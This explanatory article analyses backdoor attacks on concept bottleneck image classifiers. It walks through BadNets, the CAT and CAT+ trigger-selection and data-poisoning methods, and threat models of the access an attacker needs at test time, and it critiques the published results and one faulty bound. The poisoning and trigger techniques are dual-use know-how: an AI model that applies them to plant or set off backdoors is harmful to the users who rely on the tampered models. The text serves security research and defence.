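# Backdoor attacks on concept-based models: does the attacker need access to the concept layer at test time?

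## Backdoors, threat models and concept layers

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine learning model before deployment and that stays hidden until a particular condition, the trigger, occurs. The best-known triggers are in the input, such as a patch of pixels in an image. Some models describe their input in human-readable terms before classifying it, and some attacks place the trigger in this description. For example, a bird classifier of this type turns a photograph into a list of attributes ("red wing", "hooked beak") and then predicts the species from the list. The attacker picks a combination of attributes as the trigger, and the model predicts the species the attacker chose whenever that combination appears in the list.

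The danger of such a backdoor depends on who can produce the combination of attributes that triggers it. Users of a deployed classifier normally submit a photograph and receive an answer. The model generates the list of attributes in between, usually on somebody else's computer, and researchers disagree about how much harm an attacker can do without access to that computer.

### The sticker on the stop sign

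*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the field's standard example. A user who lacks the computing power to train a neural network sends its specification to an outside trainer, who returns the trained weights (the numbers that determine how the network behaves). The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she tests the network on images she has held back and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a set level. A malicious trainer must return a network that passes this test but gives wrong outputs on any input carrying a mark the trainer chose.

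Gu and colleagues did this by tampering with the training data of MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and added them to the training set. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean image could trigger the backdoor. They then trained an ordinary network on the combined data, and repeated the attack for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong label. On clean images, the error of the backdoored networks was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on the original data, and sometimes slightly below it. On marked images, the networks failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training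 data.

The more worrying case used a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic, in which the network had to find signs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stop signs with these stickers, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. Some classes suffered more than the averages suggest, as the bomb network recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. At that stage, the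 attacker needed no access to the network or the computer it ran on.

They also found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer (a late stage of its image processing) that fired only when the sticker was present. So even this backdoor works through intermediate values, because the sticker activates those neurons and they push the answer towards the wrong label. The attacker doesn't need to alter the neurons at test time because the network learned during training to activate them in response to the sticker.

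### How researchers measure a backdoor

Later work mostly shares one vocabulary, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, set out in a survey of the field. Some of the names vary from paper to paper, but five terms cover what a reader needs:

- The **trigger** is the pattern that the attacker uses to alter training examples and, later, to set off the backdoor.
- The **target label** is the answer the attacker wants the model to give when the trigger is present.
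- The **injection rate** (Li and colleagues call it the poisoning rate) is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. If the attacker alters M examples out of N, it is M/N.
- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered test cases that the backdoored model gets right.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of test cases carrying the trigger that the model sends to the target label.

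The attack success rate should exclude test cases whose true label is already the target, since a correct answer on them would look like a success for the attacker. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images, 100 of them from the target class. The attacker adds the trigger to the other 900, and the model assigns the target label to 810 of them. The success rate is 810/900, or 90%.

A figure like this should be compared with the same figure for a clean model, because a trigger can cause errors even without a backdoor. In one version of their traffic-sign attack, Gu and colleagues aimed to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one. The yellow square lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. It lowered the backdoored network's to 1.3%, and the backdoor caused most, but not all, of that drop.

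The success rate is also measured only on test cases to which the experimenter has already added the trigger. An attacker could easily do the same with a traffic sign, since anyone can stick a note on one. For other triggers, getting the trigger into the input may be the hardest part of the attack, and the success rate doesn't measure that difficulty.

### What a threat model states

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change at each stage of a model's life. For backdoors, the three places that matter are the training data, the model's internals, and the inference inputs, meaning whatever people give the model once it is in use.

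The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks along these lines in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of its taxonomy. An attacker's goal may be to make a system unavailable, to extract private information from it, or, as with backdoors, to violate its integrity by forcing it to give the answers the attacker wants. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the system fully and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user could find out. Gray-box covers the wide range in between, including an attacker who knows how the system represents its data before classifying it but does not have the training data.

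On capability the taxonomy is more detailed. For systems that make predictions, Vassilev and colleagues list six headings:

- control of some of the training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the test inputs
- control of the source code
- the ability to send queries and read the answers
- a "label limit", which is really a restriction: the attacker can alter training examples but cannot choose their labels

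They write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. They add that attackers can introduce backdoors in other ways, such as by tampering with the source code when an outside firm trains the model.

None of the six headings refers to the values that a deployed model computes between its input and its output. The closest is control of the model, but that means control of the parameters, which ordinarily stay fixed after training, whereas the intermediate values change with each input.

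In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel reach the same two requirements by a different method. They start from the assets in an AI system that need protecting and ask how little power over each asset an attack requires. For a conventional backdoor, the attacker must be able to *contribute* to the training dataset, which means adding data without necessarily being able to read the rest. The attacker must also be able to make *limited changes* to inference inputs, enough to overlay the trigger while leaving the rest of the input unchanged.

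Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of an image filter that blocks advertisements promoting racism or political extremism. The attacker gets harmless advertisements with a faint visual pattern into the training data, labelled as benign, and later lays the same pattern over an extremist advertisement. The attack needs both steps, because there is no backdoor if the training data stays clean, and nothing triggers the backdoor if the attacker cannot afford the advertising space. Their scheme lists activations, the intermediate values of a running model, as an asset, so it can describe an attack that requires power over them, but its entry for backdoors does not include that requirement.

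The attacker does not always need to alter inputs at test time. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors whose triggers already occur in ordinary inputs. One such backdoor makes a model rate every review containing a certain name as positive, and other people will eventually write reviews that contain the name.

None of these attackers controls the inference pipeline, the chain of steps from incoming image to outgoing prediction. Li and colleagues describe three situations in which a user may pick up a backdoor: using a third party's dataset, having a third party do the training, or using a third party's finished model. The attacker controls only the data in the first case, the data and the training schedule in the second, and the data, the schedule and the model in the third. In all three, the pipeline remains outside the attacker's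 control, and the user can, for example, add a step that processes each image before the model receives it. This lack of control is at most an inconvenience for the sticker attack, because the stop sign is in the street, where the attacker can reach it.

### Concept bottleneck models

The models with the attribute lists go back some way, but their modern form comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a fixed set of human-readable concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Write x for the input and k for the number of concepts. The concept encoder g turns x into k concept values, and the label head f turns those values into a label, so that the model's prediction is

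ŷ = f(g(x)).

The concept layer is where the k values appear in the model. Koh and colleagues make one by resizing a layer of an ordinary neural network to k neurons and adding a training penalty when a neuron's value differs from the annotated value for its concept. People have to annotate the training images with concepts, but the finished model needs only the image as input.

Their bird model uses a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for features such as wing colour and beak shape. The encoder is a large pretrained image network, which they trained further for this task. The label head is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the 112 values for each species and predicts the species with the highest score. It receives no other information about the photograph. Koh and colleagues wanted this so that a person could correct a mistaken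 concept and see the prediction change. It also means that changing the pixels can alter the predicted species only by altering some of the 112 values, and that anyone who could set those values directly could choose among the label head's outputs without changing the photograph.

The raw attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues set them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. All photographs of a species therefore carry the same list of concepts, and the 200 species yield at most 200 distinct lists out of 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) possible ones. Almost any combination an attacker might choose as a trigger therefore appears in no clean training example. This need not hold for every CBM. Koh and colleagues also graded arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as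 bone spurs, and there each image had its own annotations.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train a CBM's two parts, the encoder and the label head. The relevant difference here is whether the label head learns from concepts annotated by people or concepts predicted by the encoder.

| Training | How the encoder g learns | What the label head f learns from | Error on bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
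| Independent | From images and annotated concepts | Annotated concepts | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The same way, and before f | Concepts predicted by the finished encoder | 24.3% |
| Joint | Together with f, from annotated concepts and labels at once | Concepts predicted by the encoder as it changes | 19.9% |

An ordinary network with no concept penalty had an error of 17.5% on the same birds, so the bottleneck increases the error here, though joint training removes most of the increase. In joint training, a number λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to label errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows without limit, the procedure approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds. All three versions predicted the individual concepts well, with an average error of about 3%.

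Independently, sequentially and jointly trained models work the same way once deployed, with the label head receiving the encoder's predictions. An independent head has been trained on clean zeros and ones, but its inputs are now the encoder's estimates. If someone alters the concept annotations in the training data, an independent head learns from the altered values directly, while a sequential or joint head receives them only to the extent that the encoder has learned to reproduce them from the images.

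A backdoor can also sit in the label head, with a pattern of concept values as its trigger, as in CAT, an attack designed for CBMs. The pattern might be "red wing" on, "hooked beak" on and "webbed feet" off, with a species of albatross as the target label. During training, the attacker can use doctored concept annotations in the same way as doctored stop signs. At test time, there is no obvious equivalent of the Post-it note, because the encoder computes the concept values from each photograph, inside a pipeline that the attacker is usually assumed not to control. It is therefore unclear how anyone could set the trigger once the model is deployed.

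## What "access to concept representations" can mean

Whether CAT needs access to the concept layer depends on what "access" means, which the literature does not always specify. *Guarding the Gate* (2024), which proposes a defence against CAT, defines the attacker's aim only in terms of concept vectors: the model should behave normally on clean vectors and predict the target class on vectors that contain the trigger. This definition covers both an attacker who overwrites the encoder's output and one who submits a photograph of an unusual bird whose features the encoder maps to the trigger.

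Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) are more explicit in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, which presents CAT. They assume that a real attacker cannot change the concept vector at test time and must get the trigger into the image. In their main experiments, however, they write the trigger into the vector themselves to test the label head separately from the encoder. This is a sensible way to study the label head, but the resulting success rate does not measure how often an attacker who can only change the image would succeed.

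### Five kinds of access, and an attacker who waits

An attacker may be able to alter concept annotations in the training data. A training example for a CBM consists of a photograph x, its annotated concepts c and its label y. CAT changes (x, c, y) into (x, c ⊕ c̃, t), where c̃ is the trigger, t is the target label and ⊕ replaces the values of the chosen concepts with the trigger's values. The photograph does not change. In the main bird experiments, Lai and colleagues used a trigger of 20 concepts out of 116. They write at one point that mixing poisoned examples into the training set is enough to achieve the attack's goals without manipulating the concept layer. Poisoned examples can plant the backdoor, but they do not put the trigger into a photograph submitted at test time.

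Encoder knowledge means that the attacker has the encoder's weights, or a close copy, on their own computer. This helps the attacker design inputs but gives no control over the deployed system. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, study classifiers that convert an object, such as an app or an image, into a list of features before classifying it. Their definition includes features that a neural network computes internally, so it covers a concept encoder. An attacker usually can't just run the conversion backwards, because several objects may give the same features and some lists of features may correspond to no object. But if the conversion is differentiable, as it is in an ordinary neural network, an attacker with the weights can calculate how changing each pixel would change the features, and adjust the pixels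 accordingly. The attacker already knows which concept values to aim for, having chosen the trigger.

Read access means seeing the concept values that the deployed model computes, and write access means changing them while the model runs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues grade read and write access separately for every asset in an AI system. Write access ranges from arbitrary changes down to "influence", an indirect effect through a related asset. In their scheme, anyone who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also inspect it, but not the reverse.

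At test time, most attackers have only input control, meaning they can choose or alter the photograph, and the model computes the rest. This still gives them some power over the concept values, which depend on the photograph. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this power influence. It is much weaker than write access because the encoder determines which values the attacker can produce.

An attacker can also do nothing at test time and wait for an input that happens to contain the trigger, such as the name in a review that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used. The trigger must then be rare among ordinary inputs, because the backdoor makes the model answer incorrectly on inputs that contain it, and a common trigger would visibly lower the model's accuracy. The attacker also cannot control when the backdoor fires or on whose photograph.

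### The reachability condition

Suppose the attacker wants the label t for a photograph x. Call an input x′ permitted if the attacker can submit it in place of x and it still serves their purpose. With input control alone, the attack on x succeeds only if

some permitted x′ gives f(g(x′)) = t.

With write access, the attacker replaces the concept vector itself. Call a vector c′ permitted if the attacker is able to write it. Then it is enough that

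some permitted c′ gives f(c′) = t.

The second condition no longer involves the encoder g, so the attacker doesn't have to find a photograph that g maps to the right vector.

Much depends on the word "permitted". Without it, the condition on inputs would be trivial, because an attacker who wants the answer "albatross" could submit a photograph of an albatross. Pierazzi and colleagues give four constraints on an altered object, and each has a counterpart for bird photographs:

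- The attacker must have the means to make the change. Someone who can only put an object in front of the camera cannot set individual pixels.
- The change must preserve whatever the attacker needs to keep. Altered malware must still do harm, and an altered crow must still be a crow.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive automatic processing, such as image compression, before the model receives the input.

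They also prove two results that connect attacks on features with attacks on real objects. An attack on the object can exist only if an attack on its features exists, so if no feasible concept vector gives the label t, no permitted photograph does either. The converse does not hold in general, but it does if the attacker also knows how to produce any feasible change in the features by changing the object. The attacker does not need to meet this demanding requirement in full, since a single photograph that leads to the label t is enough.

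The usual obstacle is that features do not change one at a time. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features. For example, if an attacker paints a hooked beak onto a bird, the encoder's estimate of the beak's length may also change. This may help or spoil the attack.

Lai and colleagues formulate the problem of triggering CAT through images more strictly, requiring an altered image x′ whose concept vector g(x′) equals a given triggered vector. But an image that reproduces 18 of 20 trigger concepts could still get the target label if the head has learned to respond to most of the pattern. An exact match can also fail to get the target label if the head has learned the backdoor badly. The condition f(g(x′)) = t correctly counts the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

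### Why write access is not necessary

The argument takes five steps.

1. In a CBM, the label depends on the photograph only through the concept values, because the prediction is f(g(x)).
2. Training on altered annotations has given the label head a trigger region, a set of concept vectors that a clean head would label differently but the poisoned head labels t.
3. An attacker who can write one of these vectors into the concept layer gets t, whatever the photograph shows. Write access can therefore be sufficient.
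4. The label head receives only the vector, without any record of how it came about. If the encoder computes the same vector from a permitted photograph, the head gives the same answer. Where such a photograph exists, write access is not necessary.
5. If no permitted photograph leads into the trigger region, an attacker without write access cannot set off the backdoor. This is the only case in which the lack of write access protects the model from it.

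The first three steps follow from how a CBM works and from the assumption that the poisoning succeeded. The dispute is about the fourth, because whether a suitable photograph exists is an empirical question whose answer depends on the encoder and trigger. Lai and colleagues report that altered images received the target label in about half of their tests, so images can sometimes reach the trigger region.

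Attackers in other fields also have to turn a desired list of features into a real object, and results differ on how hard this is. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector that had no backdoor and whose conversion from app to features is neither invertible nor differentiable. They transplanted pieces of harmless apps into real malicious ones, and on average needed only minutes to produce an app that the detector classified as benign. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), however, calls this task a significant barrier for attackers who must turn a change in features into changes to network packets.

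Pierazzi and colleagues give images as a domain where the attacker can alter feature values at will. This is true when the features are pixels, since an attacker with the file can change each one independently. In a CBM the features are concepts, each computed from many pixels at once, so being able to change every pixel does not guarantee the same control over the concepts.

### A toy model with four concepts

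Take a model with four concepts, c₁ to c₄, each either 0 or 1. The clean label head computes the score

2c₁ + 2c₂ − 3

and predicts the target label when the score is positive. It therefore needs both c₁ and c₂, and it ignores c₃ and c₄. Poisoning adds 4h to the score, where h = 1 if c₃ = c₄ = 1 and h = 0 otherwise.

| Concept vector | Clean score | Poisoned score |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | −3 | −3 |
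| (1,0,0,0) | −1 | −1 |
| (0,0,1,1) | −3 | +1 |

Of the 16 possible vectors, the clean head assigns the target label to the four with c₁ = c₂ = 1. The poisoned head also assigns it to (0,0,1,1), (1,0,1,1) and (0,1,1,1), which make up the trigger region. The two heads give the same label on the other 13 vectors, so a test set without any of those three would not reveal the backdoor.

A head that only adds up weighted concepts could not hide the backdoor this well. With the rest of the formula unchanged, the weights on c₃ and c₄ would have to total more than 3 to bring (0,0,1,1) above zero. At least one of the two weights would then exceed 1.5, and adding that concept alone would raise (1,0,0,0) from −1 to a positive score, so the head would misclassify some inputs that lack the full trigger. Lai and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer of 512 units, which can respond to a combination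 of concepts without responding to each one separately.

Suppose a photograph gives (0,0,0,0) and the attacker wants the target label. An attacker who can write to c₃ and c₄ sets both to 1 and gets a score of +1. One who controls only the photograph can get the same score if a permitted photograph makes the encoder output c₃ = c₄ = 1. This attacker may not need the encoder's weights, because if c₃ is "red wing" and c₄ is "hooked beak", they can try to make both features appear in the picture.

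Read access helps the attacker learn from failed attempts. Suppose an altered photograph gives (0,0,1,0). The poisoned score is still −3, the same as for the original, so the attacker can't detect any progress from the label or the score. An attacker who can read the concept values sees that c₃ is on and that only c₄ is missing.

| The attacker's power at test time | If some permitted photograph gives c₃ = c₄ = 1 | If none does |
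|---|---|---|
| None; the attacker waits | The backdoor fires if someone happens to submit such a photograph | It never fires |
| Input control | The attacker can succeed, but has to search by guesswork | The attacker fails |
| Input control and read access | The attacker sees how close each attempt came | The attacker fails |
| Input control and encoder knowledge | The attacker can search offline | The attacker fails |
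| Write access to c₃ and c₄ | The attacker succeeds with any photograph | The attacker succeeds with any photograph |

If the attacker waits, the permitted photographs are the ones other people submit. Write access decides the outcome only in the last column. A defender who relies on that case has to show that no permitted photograph produces the trigger, and failing to find one with a single search method does not show this.

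The toy model also shows that an attacker with unlimited write access doesn't need a backdoor. The vector (1,1,0,0) scores +1 under the clean head, so an attacker who can write all four concepts can get the target label without tampering with the model. The backdoor is useful to an attacker who can change only c₃ and c₄, or who wants to avoid changing concepts that are obviously relevant to the target. CAT picks concepts with little relevance to the target class, which makes the trigger harder to notice.

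A similar caution applies to attacks through the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that adversarial patches, printed patterns that fool an unmodified model, have the same effect as pixel-pattern backdoors. If an altered photograph gives (1,1,0,0), the attack has succeeded, but the backdoor has contributed nothing. As with the traffic signs, only a comparison with a clean model shows what the backdoor added.

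### Concept scores, public encoders and retraining

Some real arrangements fall between these kinds of access. For example, an online service that returns concept scores along with the label gives its customers read access to the concept values for their own photographs, but no write access. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a comparable case, in which an attacker sends a model any queries they like and uses the answers to approximate its parameters. If the answers include concept scores, the attacker can train a copy of the encoder on pairs of photographs and concept vectors. Read access may thus lead to encoder knowledge, though the copy's quality would depend on the number of queries and the precision of the scores. A service that also accepts corrected scores and recomputes the label from them gives its customers write access.

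A public frozen encoder gives the attacker exact knowledge of the encoder without any queries. "Frozen" means that the victim uses the encoder as it is and trains only the label head, so altered annotations cannot change g and the backdoor must be entirely in f. The attacker can also check which concept patterns are reachable before choosing a trigger. CAT does not do this, as it chooses trigger concepts from the annotations and labels alone. The attacker's knowledge is exact only if the public part includes the concept layer. Lai and colleagues start from a widely available image network but add a layer with 116 outputs to predict the bird concepts. If a victim trains such a layer privately, an attacker who downloads the image network has only part of the encoder.

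In the third arrangement, the victim retrains the encoder after the attacker has obtained a copy. The attacker designs a photograph x′ using the old encoder, but the attack now depends on which concepts the new encoder predicts for it. Fine adjustments to the pixels may no longer work, because they exploited details of the old weights. A photograph of a bird that really has a red wing and a hooked beak is safer for the attacker, since any encoder that has learned these concepts properly should recognise them. If the label head stays the same, so does the trigger region, and retraining changes only which photographs the encoder maps into that region.

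Retraining the label head as well may remove the backdoor if the new training data is clean, but the new head can relearn it from the same poisoned data. Lai and colleagues trained a CBM with a vision transformer, a different type of image network, as its encoder and report a 72.05% success rate for CAT+, the stronger version of their attack. They conclude that the attack does not depend on the choice of encoder. That is fair for the backdoor in the label head, which their standard test sets off by writing the trigger into the concept layer, but it does not show whether a photograph designed for one encoder would set off the backdoor through another.

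## Experiments that write the trigger into the concept layer

The evidence that a concept-space trigger can control a CBM comes largely from experiments on CAT and its stronger version, CAT+. Lai, Huang and colleagues introduced both attacks in *CAT* (October 2024, revised August 2025). The fullest account is *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, published in a journal in April 2026. In the main tests, the experimenters write the trigger directly into the concept layer. Lai and colleagues acknowledge in the August 2025 revision that this setup "does not fully reflect the real-world constraints" of the attack.

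### How CAT and CAT+ choose a trigger

The attacker can read the entire training set but alter only a share p of it, called the injection rate. They choose these examples at random from outside the target class. The altered examples replace the originals, so a poisoned photograph appears in the training data only with false annotations and a false label. Lai and colleagues also define a version that alters only examples of the target class and keeps their correct labels, but they mainly test the version with false labels.

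CAT chooses the trigger in four steps:

1. Collect every training example of the target class and an equal number of other examples, drawn at random.
2. Fit a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, that uses the concept annotations alone to predict whether an example belongs to the target class.
3. Keep the concepts whose coefficients are closest to zero, up to the chosen trigger size.
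4. If most concept values in the dataset are 0, set all the chosen concepts to 1. If most are 1, set them all to 0.

Setting the concepts to the less common value makes the trigger stand out from ordinary concept vectors, which strengthens the attack.

CAT+ adds one concept at a time. For each remaining concept and each of its two possible values, it computes a score

Z = q(q − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₀)),

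where p₀ is the target class's share of the training examples and q is its share once the concept has the value in question. A high score means that the value and the target label tend to occur together. CAT+ takes the concept and value with the highest score, applies the change to the data, and repeats the search until the trigger is large enough. With 200 equally common species, p₀ is 0.005. A value with q = 0.02 then scores about 0.06, and one with q = 0.04 scores about 0.28.

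The published pseudocode sets the concept to the new value in the dataset and then computes q, but it does not specify which examples to change. If the change applied to every example, q would always equal p₀ and every score would be zero, so it must apply to only some of them.

Both methods need only annotations and labels. Choosing a trigger of 20 concepts took less than 2 seconds on average for CAT and about 29 seconds for CAT+. CAT selects concepts that have little to do with the target class, while CAT+ selects concept values that are associated with the target label. A CAT+ trigger may therefore contain some real evidence for the target, which makes its success rate harder to interpret.

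### The two test phases

Lai and colleagues test each poisoned model in two phases. In the first, they run the whole model on ordinary test photographs and compare its accuracy with that of an unpoisoned model, because a large drop could alert the victim.

The second phase measures the attack:

1. Remove the test photographs whose true label is the target.
2. Run the encoder g on the remaining photographs and store the concept values it predicts.
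3. Overwrite the trigger concepts in every stored vector and leave the other values as they are.
4. Run the label head f on the altered vectors and count how many receive the target label.

The resulting share is the concept-space success rate. Measuring an end-to-end success rate would instead require changing only the photograph and running the whole model.

Suppose that, for a photograph of a crow, the encoder predicts 0.97 for "black wing", 0.03 for "red wing" and 0.10 for "hooked beak". If the trigger consists of "red wing" and "hooked beak", the experimenter replaces the last two values with 1. "Black wing" stays at 0.97, so the label head receives values describing a bird whose wings are both black and red. Overwriting changes only the trigger concepts, while painting the wings in the photograph would probably change other concept values too. Overwriting also sets each trigger concept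 to exactly 0 or 1, whereas an encoder usually predicts something in between.

The pseudocode describes a slightly different test, which applies the poisoning function directly to the test examples and does not include the encoder's predictions. The poisoning function changes annotations, so this test would bypass the encoder and use annotated values for all the other concepts.

### Results for one target class

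The first of the two datasets in the main experiments is CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Lai and colleagues kept 116 attributes that each appear in at least 500 photographs, and they let photographs of the same species have different annotations. The limit of 200 distinct concept lists in Koh and colleagues' version therefore does not apply here.

The other dataset, Animals with Attributes (AwA), has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. Its trigger had 17 concepts, while the CUB trigger had 20. The target in both datasets was class 0, the first class in the list. For comparison, Lai and colleagues also poisoned models with triggers made of randomly selected concepts.

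| Dataset | Injection rate | Clean accuracy, CAT | Clean accuracy, CAT+ | Success, random concepts | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2% | 80.39% | 80.26% | 0.36% | 24.36% | 77.65% |
| CUB | 5% | 78.22% | 78.82% | 1.27% | 35.90% | 87.51% |
| CUB | 10% | 75.03% | 75.53% | 5.78% | 59.28% | 93.01% |
| AwA | 2% | 83.00% | 82.87% | 1.58% | 31.43% | 25.32% |
| AwA | 5% | 80.87% | 80.62% | 2.76% | 50.03% | 45.37% |
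| AwA | 10% | 76.13% | 76.99% | 8.96% | 64.80% | 65.32% |

Without poisoning, accuracy was 80.70% on CUB and 84.68% on AwA. Lai and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair at an injection rate of 2%, where CAT+ reduced accuracy on CUB by less than half a percentage point and still succeeded 77.65% of the time. But at 10%, the model's error rate on clean bird photographs rose from 19.3% to 24.5%, an increase of about a quarter. A victim with a trustworthy test set and a known baseline could notice this.

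An injection rate of 10% is also large compared with a single class. Each bird species makes up about 0.5% of the data on average, so the false examples of the target species would outnumber the genuine ones by about 20 to 1. Even at 2%, the ratio would be about 4 to 1. On AwA, which has 50 classes, a 10% injection rate gives about 5 false examples for each genuine one. Counting the labels in these experiments would reveal the excess, even though the photographs look normal.

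On CUB, the success rate depended heavily on the choice of concepts. At the 10% injection rate, Lai and colleagues also tried the concepts that vary most across the training set, which gave 12.65%, and those to which the model's prediction of the target is most sensitive, which gave 76.45%, well above CAT. CAT+ did not have this lead on AwA, where it did worse than CAT at injection rates of 2% and 5% and only slightly better at 10%.

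The headline result also depends on the size of the trigger. Lai and colleagues tried nine sizes on CUB, from 2 to 23 concepts. At an injection rate of 10%, these were some of the results for CAT+:

| Trigger size | 2 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 26.65% | 63.72% | 50.78% | 39.37% | 66.69% | 93.01% | 90.65% |

Larger triggers tended to work better, but a trigger of 15 concepts did worse than one of 8. The 93.01% figure is the best result among the nine sizes. The tables give one figure per setting and don't show how much it varies between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this unevenness is chance.

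Lai and colleagues call the 93.01% an upper bound on the success of Image2Trigger_c, their method for producing the trigger by altering photographs. It is a useful benchmark, but not a strict upper bound. Overwriting changes 20 concept values, while an altered photograph can change all 116, including some that are ordinary evidence for the target species. An altered photograph could therefore, in principle, succeed where the overwritten trigger fails.

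### Why the bound on accuracy loss fails

Lai and colleagues also give a formula that is supposed to limit how far accuracy can fall when the trigger is present. Write A for accuracy without the trigger and A′ for accuracy with it. Their claim is that

A − A′ ≤ p · Δ,

where p is the injection rate and Δ is the average loss of accuracy on an example that carries the trigger.

Their own results contradict this. At an injection rate of 10%, CAT+ sent 93.01% of the non-target bird photographs to the target label, which is wrong for all of them, so at most 6.99% of the answers can be right. Accuracy without the trigger was about 75%, so it fell by at least 68 percentage points. The formula allows a fall of at most 10 points, even when Δ is at its maximum of 100.

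The error is in the last step of the derivation, where Lai and colleagues replace the average loss over the test cases with p · Δ and describe p as the fraction of data points with the trigger. They have defined p as the share of training examples that the attacker altered, but the average depends on the fraction of test cases with the trigger. In the second test phase every test case carries the trigger, so that fraction is 1 and the average loss is Δ.

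The formula does make sense for a deployed model that receives a mixture of inputs. If one input in ten carried the trigger and accuracy on those inputs fell by 68 points, overall accuracy would fall by 6.8 points. The injection rate affects this result only indirectly, through how well the model learns the backdoor. Raising the rate from 2% to 10% increased the success of CAT+ on CUB by only about a fifth.

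A valid relation is easy to derive. Let S be the success rate, with A and A′ measured on the same non-target cases. Every success is an error, so A′ can be no more than 1 − S, which gives

A − A′ ≥ A + S − 1.

For the bird experiment, this is the fall of at least 68 points calculated above. This lower bound on the loss does not depend on the injection rate.

In an appendix, Lai and colleagues state that the success rate is at least the loss of accuracy divided by 1 − A, where A is the clean accuracy. With a loss of 68 points and a clean accuracy of 75%, the success rate would have to be at least 272%, which is impossible. These mistakes do not affect the measured success rates, but a defender cannot use either formula to predict the damage from a given injection rate.

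### Results for other target classes

Class 0 is an unusually easy target. Lai and colleagues repeated the CUB experiment with every fourth species as the target, 50 in all, keeping the trigger at 20 concepts and the injection rate at 10%. The summary below is calculated from their figures for each species.

| Concept-space success over 50 targets | CAT | CAT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.24% | 0.03% |
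| Median | 32.7% | 22.8% |
| Mean | 31.2% | 34.0% |
| Highest | 90.61% | 95.11% |
| Targets with success below 10% | 15 | 13 |
| Targets with success above 50% | 12 | 18 |

For CAT+, class 0 has the second-highest success rate of the 50 target classes, and only three exceed 80%. The typical result is much weaker than the headline figure, even though the experimenters wrote the trigger into the concept layer themselves. Where the success rate is close to zero, write access to these 20 concepts is not enough, because the head has not learned to respond to the trigger.

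The advantage of CAT+ over CAT also largely disappears. CAT+ has a slightly higher mean but a lower median, and it does better than CAT for only 26 of the 50 target species. The two methods can differ widely on the same species. For class 144, CAT succeeded 90.61% of the time and CAT+ 9.94%, while for class 148 the figures were 0.36% and 76.79%. An attacker who could test both methods and use the better one for each species would reach an average success rate of about 47%.

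This variation across target classes matters less to an attacker who can choose any of them. Someone who only wants to make the model unreliable could pick class 52, where CAT+ had a success rate of 95.11%. But an attacker usually wants a particular wrong answer, and these results suggest that the attack may not work for that class. Clean accuracy doesn't show whether the attack worked. With CAT+, it fell by about five points, to between about 74% and 76%, for all 50 targets, including class 176, where the success rate was 0.03%.

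The spread also weakens a comparison between the two datasets. Lai and colleagues conclude that CUB is more vulnerable than AwA, and they attribute the difference to CUB's finer-grained concepts. They compare 312 bird attributes with 85 animal attributes, although the experiments used only 116 of the bird attributes. Their conclusion rests on class 0, where CAT+ reached 93.01% on CUB and 65.32% on AwA. The only other AwA target they report, class 2, gave 79.13%. Both AwA figures are well above the CUB average of 34.0%, so the order could easily be reversed.

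Further experiments used parts of the Large-scale Attribute Dataset (LAD), which contains images of animals, electronics, fruit, vehicles and hairstyles. The success rates given for CAT+ in the text do not match the tables. The text gives 93.82% on animals, 84.56% on electronics and 96.69% on fruit, but all three figures appear under fruit in a table whose caption names CAT as the attack. The highest rates in the CAT+ tables are 79.67% on animals and 75.52% on electronics, where CAT reaches a higher maximum of 81.76%.

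The LAD results are also erratic. With a trigger of 20 concepts, CAT reached 74.33% on animals at an injection rate of 5%, but only 14.45% at 10%, even though more poisoned data should normally make a backdoor easier to learn. The experiments support the claim that concept-space triggers can work outside bird photographs, but the runs should be repeated before anyone relies on the individual percentages.

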